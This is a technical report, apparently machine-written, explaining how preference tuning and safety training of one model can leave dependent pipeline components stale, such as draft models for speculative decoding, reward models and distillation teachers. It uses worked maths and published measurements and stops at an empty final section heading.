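# How aligning one model can break other parts of an AI inference pipeline

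## What do the parts of an inference pipeline assume about one another?

An inference pipeline is the chain of models and software that turns a user's request into an answer. Developers often build a chatbot from several models and fit some of them to others. For example, a small model may guess what a large one will write next, or a scoring model may have learned from a particular model's answers. Preference tuning trains a model towards outputs that people or a scoring model prefer, and safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. Either may change only one model in the pipeline, and the other parts can then still rely on behaviour that the changed model no longer has.

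Suppose a company uses a small, fast draft model to speed up its chat model. The draft model predicts the next five tokens (words or pieces of words), and the chat model checks all five in one pass. When the predictions are good, the company gets several tokens in roughly the time it would take to generate one. The company then safety-trains the chat model. In tests, the new version declines what it should and is as helpful as before on everything else, but once deployed, it replies more slowly. The company hasn't updated the draft model, which still proposes sentences that the old version would have written. The new version rejects more of these tokens, wasting the computation spent on them.

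This case is hypothetical, but Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the mechanism in *Efficiently Aligning Draft Models via Parameter- and Data-Efficient Adaptation*. When they paired a draft model built for a general-purpose model with a version of that model tuned for mathematics, the tuned model accepted far fewer tokens per check. Safety training may well shift a model's wording less than this domain fine-tuning did, or shift it only on some requests. The company's tests correctly measured the answers, but the fault was in the speed, which they did not measure.

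Here, an *aligned model* is one that preference tuning or safety training has changed. Engineers also call a draft model "aligned" when it resembles its target, but this report uses "matched" for that. A *dependent component* is a model or stored quantity that is fitted to another model and relies on that model's behaviour. It becomes *stale* when the other model changes and nobody refits the component.

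### What a language model computes, and what tuning does to it

A language model takes in text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The sky is" it might give "blue" 0.7 and "clear" 0.1, and divide the rest among tens of thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by always taking the most likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A long answer takes thousands of these steps. The user sees only the chosen tokens, but several of the components below use the probabilities themselves. Two versions of a model can therefore write much the same answers without being interchangeable for those components.

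After the initial training on general text, developers can change these probabilities in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example requests with good answers, which raises the probability of the tokens in those answers. It is usually called domain fine-tuning when the examples all come from one field, such as mathematics or programming.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's choices between pairs of answers. A reward model learns to predict those choices. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. The models therefore depend on one another well before deployment. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the method as "training multiple, different AI models in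 sequence and then linking them together".

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of paired answers but needs no separate reward model. It widens the probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers, measured relative to a fixed reference model. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for software that runs DPO, the gap typically widens because the rejected answer becomes less likely, rather than because the preferred one becomes more likely.

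Developers use the methods above for safety training, which is defined more by its goal than by an algorithm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does it, using SFT followed by reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained its earlier models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. It trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The reward in the reinforcement learning stage is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so an answer that scores zero on either gets no reward.

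The change shows up in the wording. In one of their examples, the older model o3 refuses a request about igniting pyrotechnics with a one-sentence apology. GPT-5, given a differently worded request for the same information, declines, explains why, and lists relevant standards and other help it can give. The two models differ in more than their safety training, but a draft model that had learned to predict the one-sentence apology would be little help in predicting the longer reply.

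### The dependencies one by one

Preference tuning measures how far the trained model has moved from a fixed *reference model*. The penalty in RLHF and the probability gap in DPO both depend on the reference model. It is normally a copy of the model made before training, and Hugging Face's trainer uses such a copy unless the user supplies another model.

A *reward model* scores a finished answer. It learned from answers written by one or more earlier models, and its scores are most reliable on similar answers. A *value function* estimates the reward that a particular model will earn if it continues from a partial output, so it depends more closely on that model. Suppose an answer begins "To open the lock without a key, first". The old version of the model might have continued with instructions, while the aligned version stops and declines. The same opening now leads to a different reward,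 but a value function fitted to the old version will still return the old estimate.

In speculative decoding, the technique in the opening example, a *draft model* proposes tokens and a large *target model* checks them. The target keeps the proposed tokens up to the first one it rejects, and replaces that one. Some draft models are standalone small language models. Others, such as the EAGLE family, are lightweight attachments that take the target's internal state as input, and Red Hat (2025) warns that these work only with the model they were trained for.

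In distillation, a *student* model learns to reproduce the answers or token probabilities of a *teacher* model. Distillation has become a large part of how laboratories finish training their models. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which developers train a separate specialist for each skill, then train one student on all of them. The Chinese model Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten. This works only if the teacher's probabilities contain information the student can use, and retuning the teacher can change whether they do.

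*Guidance* is used mostly in image generators, many of which start from noise and remove it in steps. Under classifier-free guidance (CFG), the generator makes two predictions at each step, a conditional one that uses the prompt and an unconditional one that ignores it. It then pushes the image away from the unconditional prediction and towards the conditional one. This assumes that the difference between the two predictions is the effect of the prompt. If preference tuning changes one prediction more than the other, the difference also includes the effect of the tuning.

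| Component | What it assumes about the model it serves | Symptom if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | The model in training started from this reference, or from something close to it | Weaker or misdirected training signal |
| Reward model | The model's answers resemble those the reward model learned to score | Misdirected training signal, or a worse choice among finished answers |
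| Value function | The model will continue a partial output much as the earlier version did | Worse output where the value function steers generation; weaker signal in training |
| Draft model | The target favours the same next tokens as when the draft learned to imitate it | Lost speed |
| Teacher, for a student | The teacher's probabilities still hold information the student can learn from | Weaker training signal, and so a weaker student |
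| Unconditional prediction, for guidance | It differs from the conditional prediction only through the prompt | Worse images |

The entry for draft models holds for the exact form of the checking rule, which guarantees that the output follows the target model's probabilities. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested a draft model trained on reversed preferences so that it favoured harmful answers. The output was byte-for-byte identical to the output with an ordinary draft model. The target model was unchanged in that test, and the software always chose the most likely token. Some systems loosen the checking rule to gain speed, which removes the guarantee.

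### Errors, silent failures and when they happen

Some mismatches stop the program from running. vLLM's *Draft Models* explains that the serving software requires the draft and target models to share a vocabulary by default. In *Speculative Decoding with Qwen Models*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user describes pairing two Qwen models on the assumption that models from one family would share a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). The tokenizers differed, and the user got an error. This sort of failure is a nuisance but does little harm, because it is caught before the system is deployed.

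Software can even catch some kinds of staleness this way. Hugging Face's trainer has one setting that updates the reference model during training and another that computes the reference's probabilities once, before training, and stores them. It does not allow both, because the stored probabilities would be out of date after the first update. The trainer can detect this conflict from the settings alone.

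Preference tuning and safety training usually change a model's weights but not its vocabulary, architecture or file format, so compatibility checks on those properties find no mismatch. A draft model made for last month's version loads without an error alongside this month's. Similarly, if a user gives the DPO trainer the wrong checkpoint as a reference, the trainer uses it directly, and the run can finish as long as the model has the right shape. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* warns that draft and target can drift apart during reinforcement learning until the technique yields "negative returns", meaning that generation still runs but would be faster without a draft model.

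*EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) already uses the phrase "silent errors" in a related sense, for bugs in serving software that degrade a model's output without any error message. The paper's tool looks for the cause by comparing the faulty program's intermediate results with those of a second program that handles the same model correctly. On a benchmark of real bugs, its first diagnosis was right 80% of the time. This comparison would probably miss a stale component, because both programs would load the same outdated value function, run it correctly and get the same results.

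When a component acts also matters. Draft models, guidance, and value functions that steer generation usually act at run time, on each request, so replacing a stale one or switching it off ends the harm. Reference models and teachers act during training, and reward models mostly do too. A poor signal from one of these affects the new model's weights, and the effect remains after the developers discard the component.

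Some parts are used both in training and at run time. A reward model can also pick the best of several finished answers at run time. Reinforcement learning requires the model to write enormous numbers of practice answers, and some laboratories use draft models to speed this up. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the report on a scientific model, describes a fixed draft as becoming "increasingly stale" while reinforcement learning updates the target. The model's developers therefore trained the draft continuously alongside the target, and speculative decoding then made the whole training run about 1.7 times faster.

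The obvious remedy is to refit the other parts whenever the main model changes, but this often takes a lot of work. In *Speculative Decoding in the Wild* (2026), an engineer whose team built draft models for Llama 2 and Llama 3 recalls that for every new target checkpoint they had to retrain the draft, check acceptance again and retune how far ahead it should guess. Distributing the new draft can also be difficult. In *FlexSpec* (2026), Li, Kong and colleagues consider draft models that sit on users' phones while the target runs in a data centre. They estimate that sending one phone a new 3.2-gigabyte draft takes nearly ten minutes over a 4G connection, which is hard to justify if the target changes every day.

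### "Changing anything changes everything"

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) described the general problem years before chatbots became common products. Drawing on experience at Google, the paper argued that machine learning is quick to deploy but expensive to maintain. "Technical debt", a metaphor Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992, means the extra work that moving fast in software creates later. The paper is best known for the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which it applied to models that combine many input signals. If the values of one signal change, the weights the model should give all the others may change too, so engineers can't improve one part in isolation.

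Two of their cases are similar to this one. In a correction cascade, engineers have a model for one problem and need an answer to a slightly different one, so they train a second model to correct the first model's output. Improving the first model can then make the whole system worse, because the second goes on correcting errors that are no longer there. In the other case, a model is trained on a badly calibrated input signal and adapts to the miscalibration. Someone then repairs the signal without telling anyone, and the model's output gets worse. Safety training can likewise improve one model and still cause trouble in a pipeline, because other components had adapted to that model's earlier behaviour.

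Sculley and colleagues also worried about "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owners knowing. Such consumers are nearly unavoidable when a model's weights can be downloaded, and a developer who releases a new version cannot refit the draft models or students that strangers built on the old one. One remedy they discussed was to keep a frozen, versioned copy of a signal until someone has vetted the new one. A reference model is such a copy by design. Sculley and colleagues acknowledged that a frozen copy may go stale and that maintaining several versions costs money.

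Later work still draws on this idea. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, a study of how engineers run machine learning in practice, Shankar and Garcia (2024) restate the principle with the example of a default value whose change from 0 to -1 drastically alters a whole system's behaviour. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists entanglement, the heading under which the 2015 paper introduced CACE, among the recognised kinds of technical debt.

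The slogan is too strong as a description of current pipelines. Developers can usually list which of their components they fitted to which model. The exact checking rule in speculative decoding also keeps a bad draft from changing the distribution of the text, although it doesn't prevent the loss of speed. A value function that steers generation has no such check, so its mistakes can affect the answer. A reference model used during training has no such check either.

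## What does preference or safety training change in a model's outputs?

The penalty that RLHF applies when a model moves away from its reference model is usually a constant, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let old(y) and new(y) be the probabilities that the reference model and the trained model give to an answer y, and let r(y) be the reward for that answer. The aim of training is then to maximise

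average of r(y) − β × KL(new ‖ old), where KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) ln[new(y) / old(y)].

A short rearrangement gives the maximum. Define a third distribution, tilted(y) = old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes its probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the line above turns it into

β ln Z − β × KL(new ‖ tilted).

Z does not depend on the new model. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible new model is therefore the tilted distribution itself:

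new(y) = old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. For example, suppose a model can choose among three tokens, where token B has a reward of 1, the other two have a reward of 0, and β is 0.5.

| Token | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward / 0.5) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.76 |
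| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The products add up to 2.92, which is Z, and dividing each one by Z gives the last column. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences) is 0.46. Entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, falls from about 1.03 to 0.69 nats (units based on natural logarithms). That is equivalent to going from 2.8 equally likely options to 2.0.

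A is still two and a half times as likely as C because both received the same reward. The size of the shift depends heavily on β. At β = 2, B would rise only to 0.41.

The formula applies to whole answers, but several of the dependent components work one token at a time. For a single token, the multiplier is the average of exp(r/β) over the old model's possible continuations after that token, divided by the same average before the token was fixed. Probabilities therefore change a lot where different tokens lead to very different rewards, and stay roughly the same where all continuations have about the same reward.

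Real training only approximates this. DPO aims at the same tilted distribution, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Alignment Paradox* that its loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, so the loss sets no stopping point. When they trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes over the data, the gap between the raw scores of its two most likely tokens grew from 3.61 after the first pass to 4.51 after the last. Some reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, which corresponds to β approaching zero. In that limit, the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, but in practice training ends well before that.

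### Where in a reply the probability moves

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with their base models, which had received only the initial training on general text. They gave both versions harmful requests with harmful answers attached and computed the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions at each token of the answer. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. When Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote its own replies to such requests, 96.1% opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

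The token-level formula explains part of this pattern. The first word of a reply to a harmful request largely determines whether the reply will be a refusal, so rewards differ widely depending on that word. After "I cannot help with", almost every continuation is a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that the effective training signal in SFT and DPO is concentrated near the tokens that begin a refusal, because the base model already continues a refusal consistently once it has begun.

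But under the formula, a model would also become more likely to stop partway through a harmful answer, since stopping earns more reward than continuing. Qi and colleagues found little change that deep into harmful answers. Their explanation is that a model that always opens with a refusal almost never writes such text during training, so it receives no penalty for how it would continue.

Some newer safety training affects tokens further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much less likely the aligned model was to produce each token of an unsafe answer. At positions 20 to 100, the average drop in log-probability was 3.3 for the baseline, which makes a token roughly 27 times less likely, and 9.0 for the paper's staged method. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason about whether a request was harmful before answering. They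 rewarded both the reasoning and the final answer, so the training signal does not depend on the opening words alone. They also removed the part of each safety update that conflicted with general reasoning, and report safer models that reason as well as before.

On ordinary requests, much of the difference between a base model and its chat version is in style. According to *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), the two choose the same token at most positions. They disagree mainly on words such as discourse markers, and less often as the reply goes on. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, instead tend to keep disagreeing with an ordinary model at the start of each sentence. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model. The tokens that the base model still favoured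 more than the chat model did were most often formatting and punctuation, though some of this difference may come from the version change.

A few style tokens can affect everything after them. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) had the base model Llama-3-70B write answers, with a much smaller chat model supplying a word whenever the base model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these interventions came early in the answer, and the base model's later choices became much more predictable. This suggests that tuning partly steers a model onto predictable paths it had already learned. A component that handles only the later tokens may therefore receive output fairly similar to the old model's, provided that it has the same opening as context.

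Training can also change the length of a model's answers, but does not always. The formula makes longer answers more likely only if the reward favours them. Huang and colleagues put short factual questions to each stage of two openly documented series of models. In the Zephyr series, built on Mistral-7B, correct answers averaged 3 tokens for the base model, 10 after SFT and 29 after DPO. In the Tülu 3 series, built on Llama-3.1-8B, they averaged about 3 tokens at every stage.

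### Entropy usually falls, but reinforcement learning can raise it

Yang and colleagues measured concentration with a "branching factor", the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is the same conversion that gave 2.8 and 2.0 options in the three-token example. Chat models typically had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. The difference could be even larger at the start of a reply, where a chat model's branching factor could be as low as 1.2, compared with 12 for the base model. But the gap depends on the sampling settings. At a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, the branching factors on science and mathematics questions were 1.31 for Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its chat version.

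These comparisons cover SFT and preference tuning together. To separate the stages, Huang and colleagues tracked the entropy of the first token on factual questions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) generated 16 answers to each prompt from two versions of the open Olmo 3 model and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In both studies, the final training stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses a program to check answers and no preference data.

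| Models and measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, first-token entropy in nats | 3.63 | 2.82 | 2.15 | 1.94 |
| Zephyr, first-token entropy in nats | 3.15 | 1.98 | 0.70 | no such stage |
| Olmo 3 Think, diversity of meaning, % of base | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, diversity of meaning, % of base | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |

For Tülu 3, the fall is equivalent to going from about 38 equally likely first tokens to about 7. DPO lowers the figure in every row, but by 23 points for Olmo 3 Instruct and only 4 for Olmo 3 Think. Think's SFT data came from just two teacher models and had already removed most of the diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data matters as well as the method. The two Olmo versions aren't fully independent, because Instruct's training started from Think's SFT model.

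A model's wording can become more varied while its meaning becomes less varied. On creative writing prompts, Olmo 3 Think's score for lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only one kind of variety could get the direction of the change wrong for a component that depends on the other.

Reinforcement learning can also increase entropy, as it slightly increased diversity in Olmo 3 Think. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026), from the Qwen team, reports that entropy often stays high or gradually rises during this training because the training encourages exploration. Higher entropy makes the model's next token harder for a draft model to guess. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026), from another Alibaba group, traces part of the effect to the limit on how much a single update may raise a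 token's probability. A limit of 0.28 left entropy higher than 0.2 did. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training runs in which entropy collapsed and others in which it exploded.

The exponential tilt can raise entropy. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the second gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. At β = 0.5, the new probabilities are about 0.68, 0.28 and 0.04. Entropy rises from 0.39 to 0.74 nats because the rewarded token was originally unlikely. Preference tuning lowers entropy when it mostly reinforces outputs that were already likely, or when it shifts enough probability to a different output for that output to dominate.

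### Calibration often gets worse

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises research since 2022 which found that models are generally well calibrated after their initial training, and that SFT and RLHF make their calibration worse. Huang and colleagues found the same in more recent models. On 22,267 factual questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.018 for the Llama-3.1-8B base model and 0.262 for its chat version. The exact gaps are inconsistent between the paper's tables, but the chat models are far worse calibrated in all of them.

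Some of the increase in confident errors comes from the chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message. Huang and colleagues counted wrong answers that had a probability of at least 95%. For Llama-3-8B, the base model gave 18, while the chat model gave 637 with its template and 108 without it. Removing the template eliminated about 85% of the increase for Llama, about two thirds for Qwen3-8B and about half for Mistral-7B. The counts for Llama and Qwen therefore do not support the researchers' view that most of the increase comes from the model's weights. The weights still mattered, since without the template the chat models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. When developers change both the template and the weights, a component that depends on the model could be sensitive to either change.

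Preference tuning does not always make calibration worse. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) started with Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained three copies on the same data, one each with SFT, DPO and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. Calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034 with SFT, 0.117 with DPO and 0.135 with GRPO. The paper attributes the smaller improvements from DPO and GRPO to higher accuracy rather than more sensible confidence. The results show that SFT can repair calibration, at least when it trains on the tasks in the test. A student model that learns from a teacher's probabilities would be trained on any of these changes in confidence.

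### Is this specific to alignment?

Any fine-tuning can change a model's probabilities. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) studied clinical models that had further pre-training on medical text but no preference tuning. The token frequencies in their answers still shifted, mostly within the first two billion tokens of training. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), lengthening supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from 1 to 5.8 passes over the data cut entropy from 0.227 to 0.120 nats.

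SFT often moves a model further than reinforcement learning does. The Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Depending on the algorithm, more than 83% or more than 98% of token positions kept almost the same distribution. The changes were largest near the beginning of a response, with a smaller rise at the end. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions, spread throughout the response. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also found consistently lower KL divergence after reinforcement learning than after SFT on mathematics. Neither study tested preference tuning or safety training, so the sparse changes may not carry over to RLHF.

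Comparing a base model with a chat model can't show what alignment did, because the chat model has also learned to hold a conversation. *ShallowDefend* (2026) comes closest to the right control. It compares a base model, a safety-trained model that assesses a request before deciding how to respond, and an otherwise similar fine-tuned model without the safety alignment. Both fine-tuned models differed sharply from the base model at the first token. They differed from each other mainly during the assessment, most of all around the token that announces the decision, and then converged. With only the base model for comparison, the first-token shift would have looked like an effect of safety training, but it came from learning the new format.

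A fuller test would train two copies of one chat model on the same requests for the same number of steps, one with preference or safety data and the other with neutral answers of similar length and format. Researchers would measure both copies on harmful and ordinary requests, using the same chat template. If both copies' outputs changed by the same amount and in the same places, the cause would be fine-tuning in general. If they differed only in refusals or in the qualities that the reward favours, that would suggest alignment was the cause. The test would also need to be repeated with different starting models, because the same kind of reinforcement learning increased diversity in Olmo 3 Think and reduced it in Olmo 3 Instruct.

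The cause makes little difference to an engineer with a stale component, because a draft model fails in the same way whatever changed its target model. The cause matters mainly when interpreting the evidence, since a failure measured after domain fine-tuning may be larger or smaller after safety training.

### Why accuracy can stay the same

Most benchmarks check only whether each reply's final answer is right, so they miss nearly everything described above. Suppose A is the correct token in the three-token example and the reward goes to A instead of B. The new probabilities are then about 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05, a total variation distance of 0.38 from the original distribution. Software that always takes the most likely token chooses A both before and after training, so the score does not change. Longer replies can change even more without affecting the score, since a model can reach the same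 answer in entirely different words. Gains on some questions can also cancel losses on others in the overall score.

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in the probabilities they assign. In Yang and colleagues' tests on science and mathematics questions, Llama-3-70B scored 78.0% and its chat version 78.5% under common sampling settings, which lower the temperature and cut off unlikely tokens. When tokens were sampled from the full distributions, the base model scored 63.5% and the chat model 75.9%, because the base model gave much more probability to poor continuations. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the three copies scored 82.0%, 81.3% and 80.6%, although their calibration errors differed by a factor of four.

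Training can also change a model's accuracy a lot while changing few of its token choices. The Qwen Pilot Team had a base model write solutions and replaced a small fraction of its tokens with choices from a version trained by reinforcement learning. This was enough to recover the trained model's gains, even though the two models agreed almost everywhere else.

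## Why can a stale draft model slow down an aligned target?

Even a few changed token choices matter in speculative decoding, because the target model throws away everything the draft proposed after the first rejected token. The technique works in rounds:

1. The draft model writes a few tokens, say four, sampling each one from its own probabilities, q.
2. The target model reads all four in one pass and computes its own probabilities, p, at every position. This takes little longer than generating one token, because a processor that writes one token at a time spends most of each step fetching the model's weights from memory.
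3. The software goes through the proposed tokens in order and accepts each token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If the target gives x at least as much probability as the draft did, x always passes.
4. At the first rejection, the software drops that token and all later ones. It draws a replacement from the probability the draft left uncovered, which is p(x) − q(x) wherever this is positive, rescaled to add up to 1. If all four tokens pass, the target adds a fifth from the same pass.

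The chance that the draft proposes x and the software accepts it is q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which is simply the smaller of p(x) and q(x). Adding this up over all tokens gives the acceptance rate:

a = Σ min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − TV(p, q),

where TV is the total variation distance.

In the three-token example, preference tuning moved the target's probabilities for A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07. Before tuning, a draft model that matched the target exactly had every token accepted. The draft still proposes A half the time, but the target now accepts A only about a third of the time (0.17/0.5). It also accepts C about a third of the time, and it always accepts B. The overall acceptance rate is therefore 0.17 + 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.54. Every rejected token is replaced with B, because B is the only token that has a higher probability under the target than under the draft. B's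 share of the output is then 0.30 + 0.46 = 0.76, which matches the target's probability.

Many systems use a simpler rule, called greedy drafting here, in which the draft proposes only its most likely token and the software accepts it with probability p(x). Li and colleagues, of the Qwen team, call this target-only sampling and note that it avoids storing the draft's probabilities. When the target also always picks its most likely token (temperature 0), the software accepts a proposal only if it matches the target's choice. The table gives the acceptance rate in the example under each rule.

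| Rule | Before tuning | B rewarded, old draft | B rewarded, retrained draft | A rewarded, old draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling: accept with probability min(1, p/q) | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Greedy drafting: accept with probability p | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Temperature 0: accept if the top tokens match | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under greedy drafting, tuning towards B cuts the old draft's acceptance rate from 0.50 to 0.17, yet a retrained draft would reach 0.76. The tuned target is easier to predict than the old one, but only for a draft retrained to match it. An engineer who compares the new acceptance rate only with the old one would underestimate the gain from retraining.

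A stale draft doesn't always slow the system down. In the last column, the reward goes to A, which was already the most likely token. The draft is just as out of date, but greedy drafting works better than before because the target picks A more often.

### How acceptance turns into speed

A proposed token counts only if all the earlier ones in its round passed. If each token has the same chance a of passing and the draft proposes k tokens, the expected number of tokens per check is

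1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a).

The 1 at the start is the token the target supplies itself, so each check produces at least one token even if the target rejects the whole draft. With k = 4, an acceptance rate of 0.9 gives 4.1 tokens per check, 0.7 gives 2.8, and 0.5 gives 1.9.

A round also takes longer than an ordinary step, since the draft has to run and the target has to score several positions. Drafting saves time only if the tokens gained make up for this extra time. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at NVIDIA of n-gram drafting, which needs no draft model. This method gained 2.47 tokens per check, but generation took 40% longer than with no drafting.

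Proposing more tokens does not fix the slowdown. With a proper draft model on one of the two tasks tested, going from three proposed tokens to five raised the tokens per check from 2.77 to 3.23 but reduced the speed from 1.53 to 0.84 times that of ordinary generation.

The effect of drafting on speed also depends on the number of simultaneous requests, because a busy processor has little spare capacity for checking tokens that it may throw away. In *ReSpec*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a drafting configuration for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that ran 1.46 times as fast as ordinary generation with two requests at a time, but only 0.76 times as fast with 32. A stale draft is therefore more likely to slow generation on a busy server than in a developer's quick test with one request.

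EAGLE-2 uses the draft's confidence to decide which branches to grow in a tree of alternative continuations. *Beat the long tail* (2025) points out that this confidence stops predicting acceptance when the target's weights change, so engineers may have to retune the tree-building thresholds as well as retrain the draft.

### Measured losses after chat tuning

*Multi-Candidate Speculative Decoding* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested the same small draft model, LLaMA-68M, with several targets on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Vicuna is LLaMA after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conversations. LLaMA2-13B-chat is more relevant here because Meta trained it with SFT, RLHF and safety training. The researchers also fine-tuned the draft on conversations like those used for Vicuna. The acceptance rates below are for temperature 0, and the tokens per check are calculated from the formula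 with k = 4.

| Target | Acceptance, original draft | Tokens per check | Acceptance, chat-tuned draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 0.76 | 3.11 | 0.75 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.49 | 1.91 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.75 | 3.05 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA2-13B-chat | 0.47 | 1.84 | 0.55 |

The formula fits their measurements well. For LLaMA-13B with five proposed tokens, it predicts 3.36 tokens per check, and they measured 3.35. For Vicuna-13B with two proposed tokens, it predicts 1.73, and they measured 1.72. At the best draft length for each target, drafting made LLaMA-13B 2.57 times as fast but Vicuna-13B only 1.49 times as fast.

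The draft in this experiment was not strictly stale, because nobody had fitted it to LLaMA-13B. Its developers trained it from scratch on Wikipedia and web text, so it resembled a base model more than a chat model. Part of the gap may also come from how base models behave. They often repeat themselves at temperature 0, and repetition is easy to predict. At temperature 1, where repetition is rarer, the gap was smaller, with 0.51 for LLaMA2-13B and 0.35 for its chat version. The chat-tuned draft nearly closed that gap, with 0.49 for the base model and 0.46 for the chat version.

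Instruction tuning can lower acceptance much more on some tasks than on others. With a small draft from the OPT family, acceptance on Alpaca was 0.83 for OPT-30B and 0.81 for its instruction-tuned version, OPT-IML-30B. On a translation task, it fell from 0.80 to 0.40. Testing only on everyday instructions like Alpaca's would have missed the large drop.

### Measured losses after domain fine-tuning

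The largest published losses come from domain fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues trained an EAGLE-2-style draft model for Qwen2.5-7B, then used it unchanged with three specialised models derived from that target. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the old draft with Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an acceptance length of 1.17 and ran at 0.85 times the speed of ordinary generation. Adapting the draft raised the acceptance length to 4.79 and the speed to 3.06 times that of ordinary generation. The table gives averages over five benchmarks in each field, with acceptance length first and speed second.

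| Target's field | Old draft, temperature 0 | Adapted draft, temperature 0 | Old draft, temperature 1 | Adapted draft, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.19, 0.84× | 5.18, 3.27× | 1.10, 0.69× | 3.41, 2.06× |
| Code | 1.75, 1.18× | 5.18, 3.11× | 1.31, 0.80× | 4.48, 2.30× |
| Medicine | 2.15, 1.39× | 4.21, 2.66× | 1.49, 0.92× | 3.00, 1.69× |

At temperature 1, all three specialised models would have run faster without a draft model. Dividing acceptance length by speed shows that a round with the old draft took about as long as one and a half ordinary steps, so each round had to produce roughly 1.5 tokens to break even.

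The paper's formula counts only accepted draft tokens, but the reported figures probably also include the target's own token, since some exceed the draft tree's maximum depth of five. If so, an acceptance length of 1.17 means the target accepted about one draft token in every six checks.

The type of draft may help explain why these losses were so much larger than those on LLaMA and Vicuna. Fine-tuning changes both what an EAGLE draft has to predict and the internal signals it predicts from, whereas a standalone draft such as LLaMA-68M takes only the text as input. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

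The size of the change to the target matters too. Qwen made its mathematics and code models by continuing pre-training on very large specialist datasets, which probably changed them more than an ordinary round of preference tuning would. With OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, a mathematics model derived from Qwen2.5-14B, the old draft still made generation 1.28 times as fast as ordinary decoding at temperature 0.

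### What this implies for preference tuning and safety training

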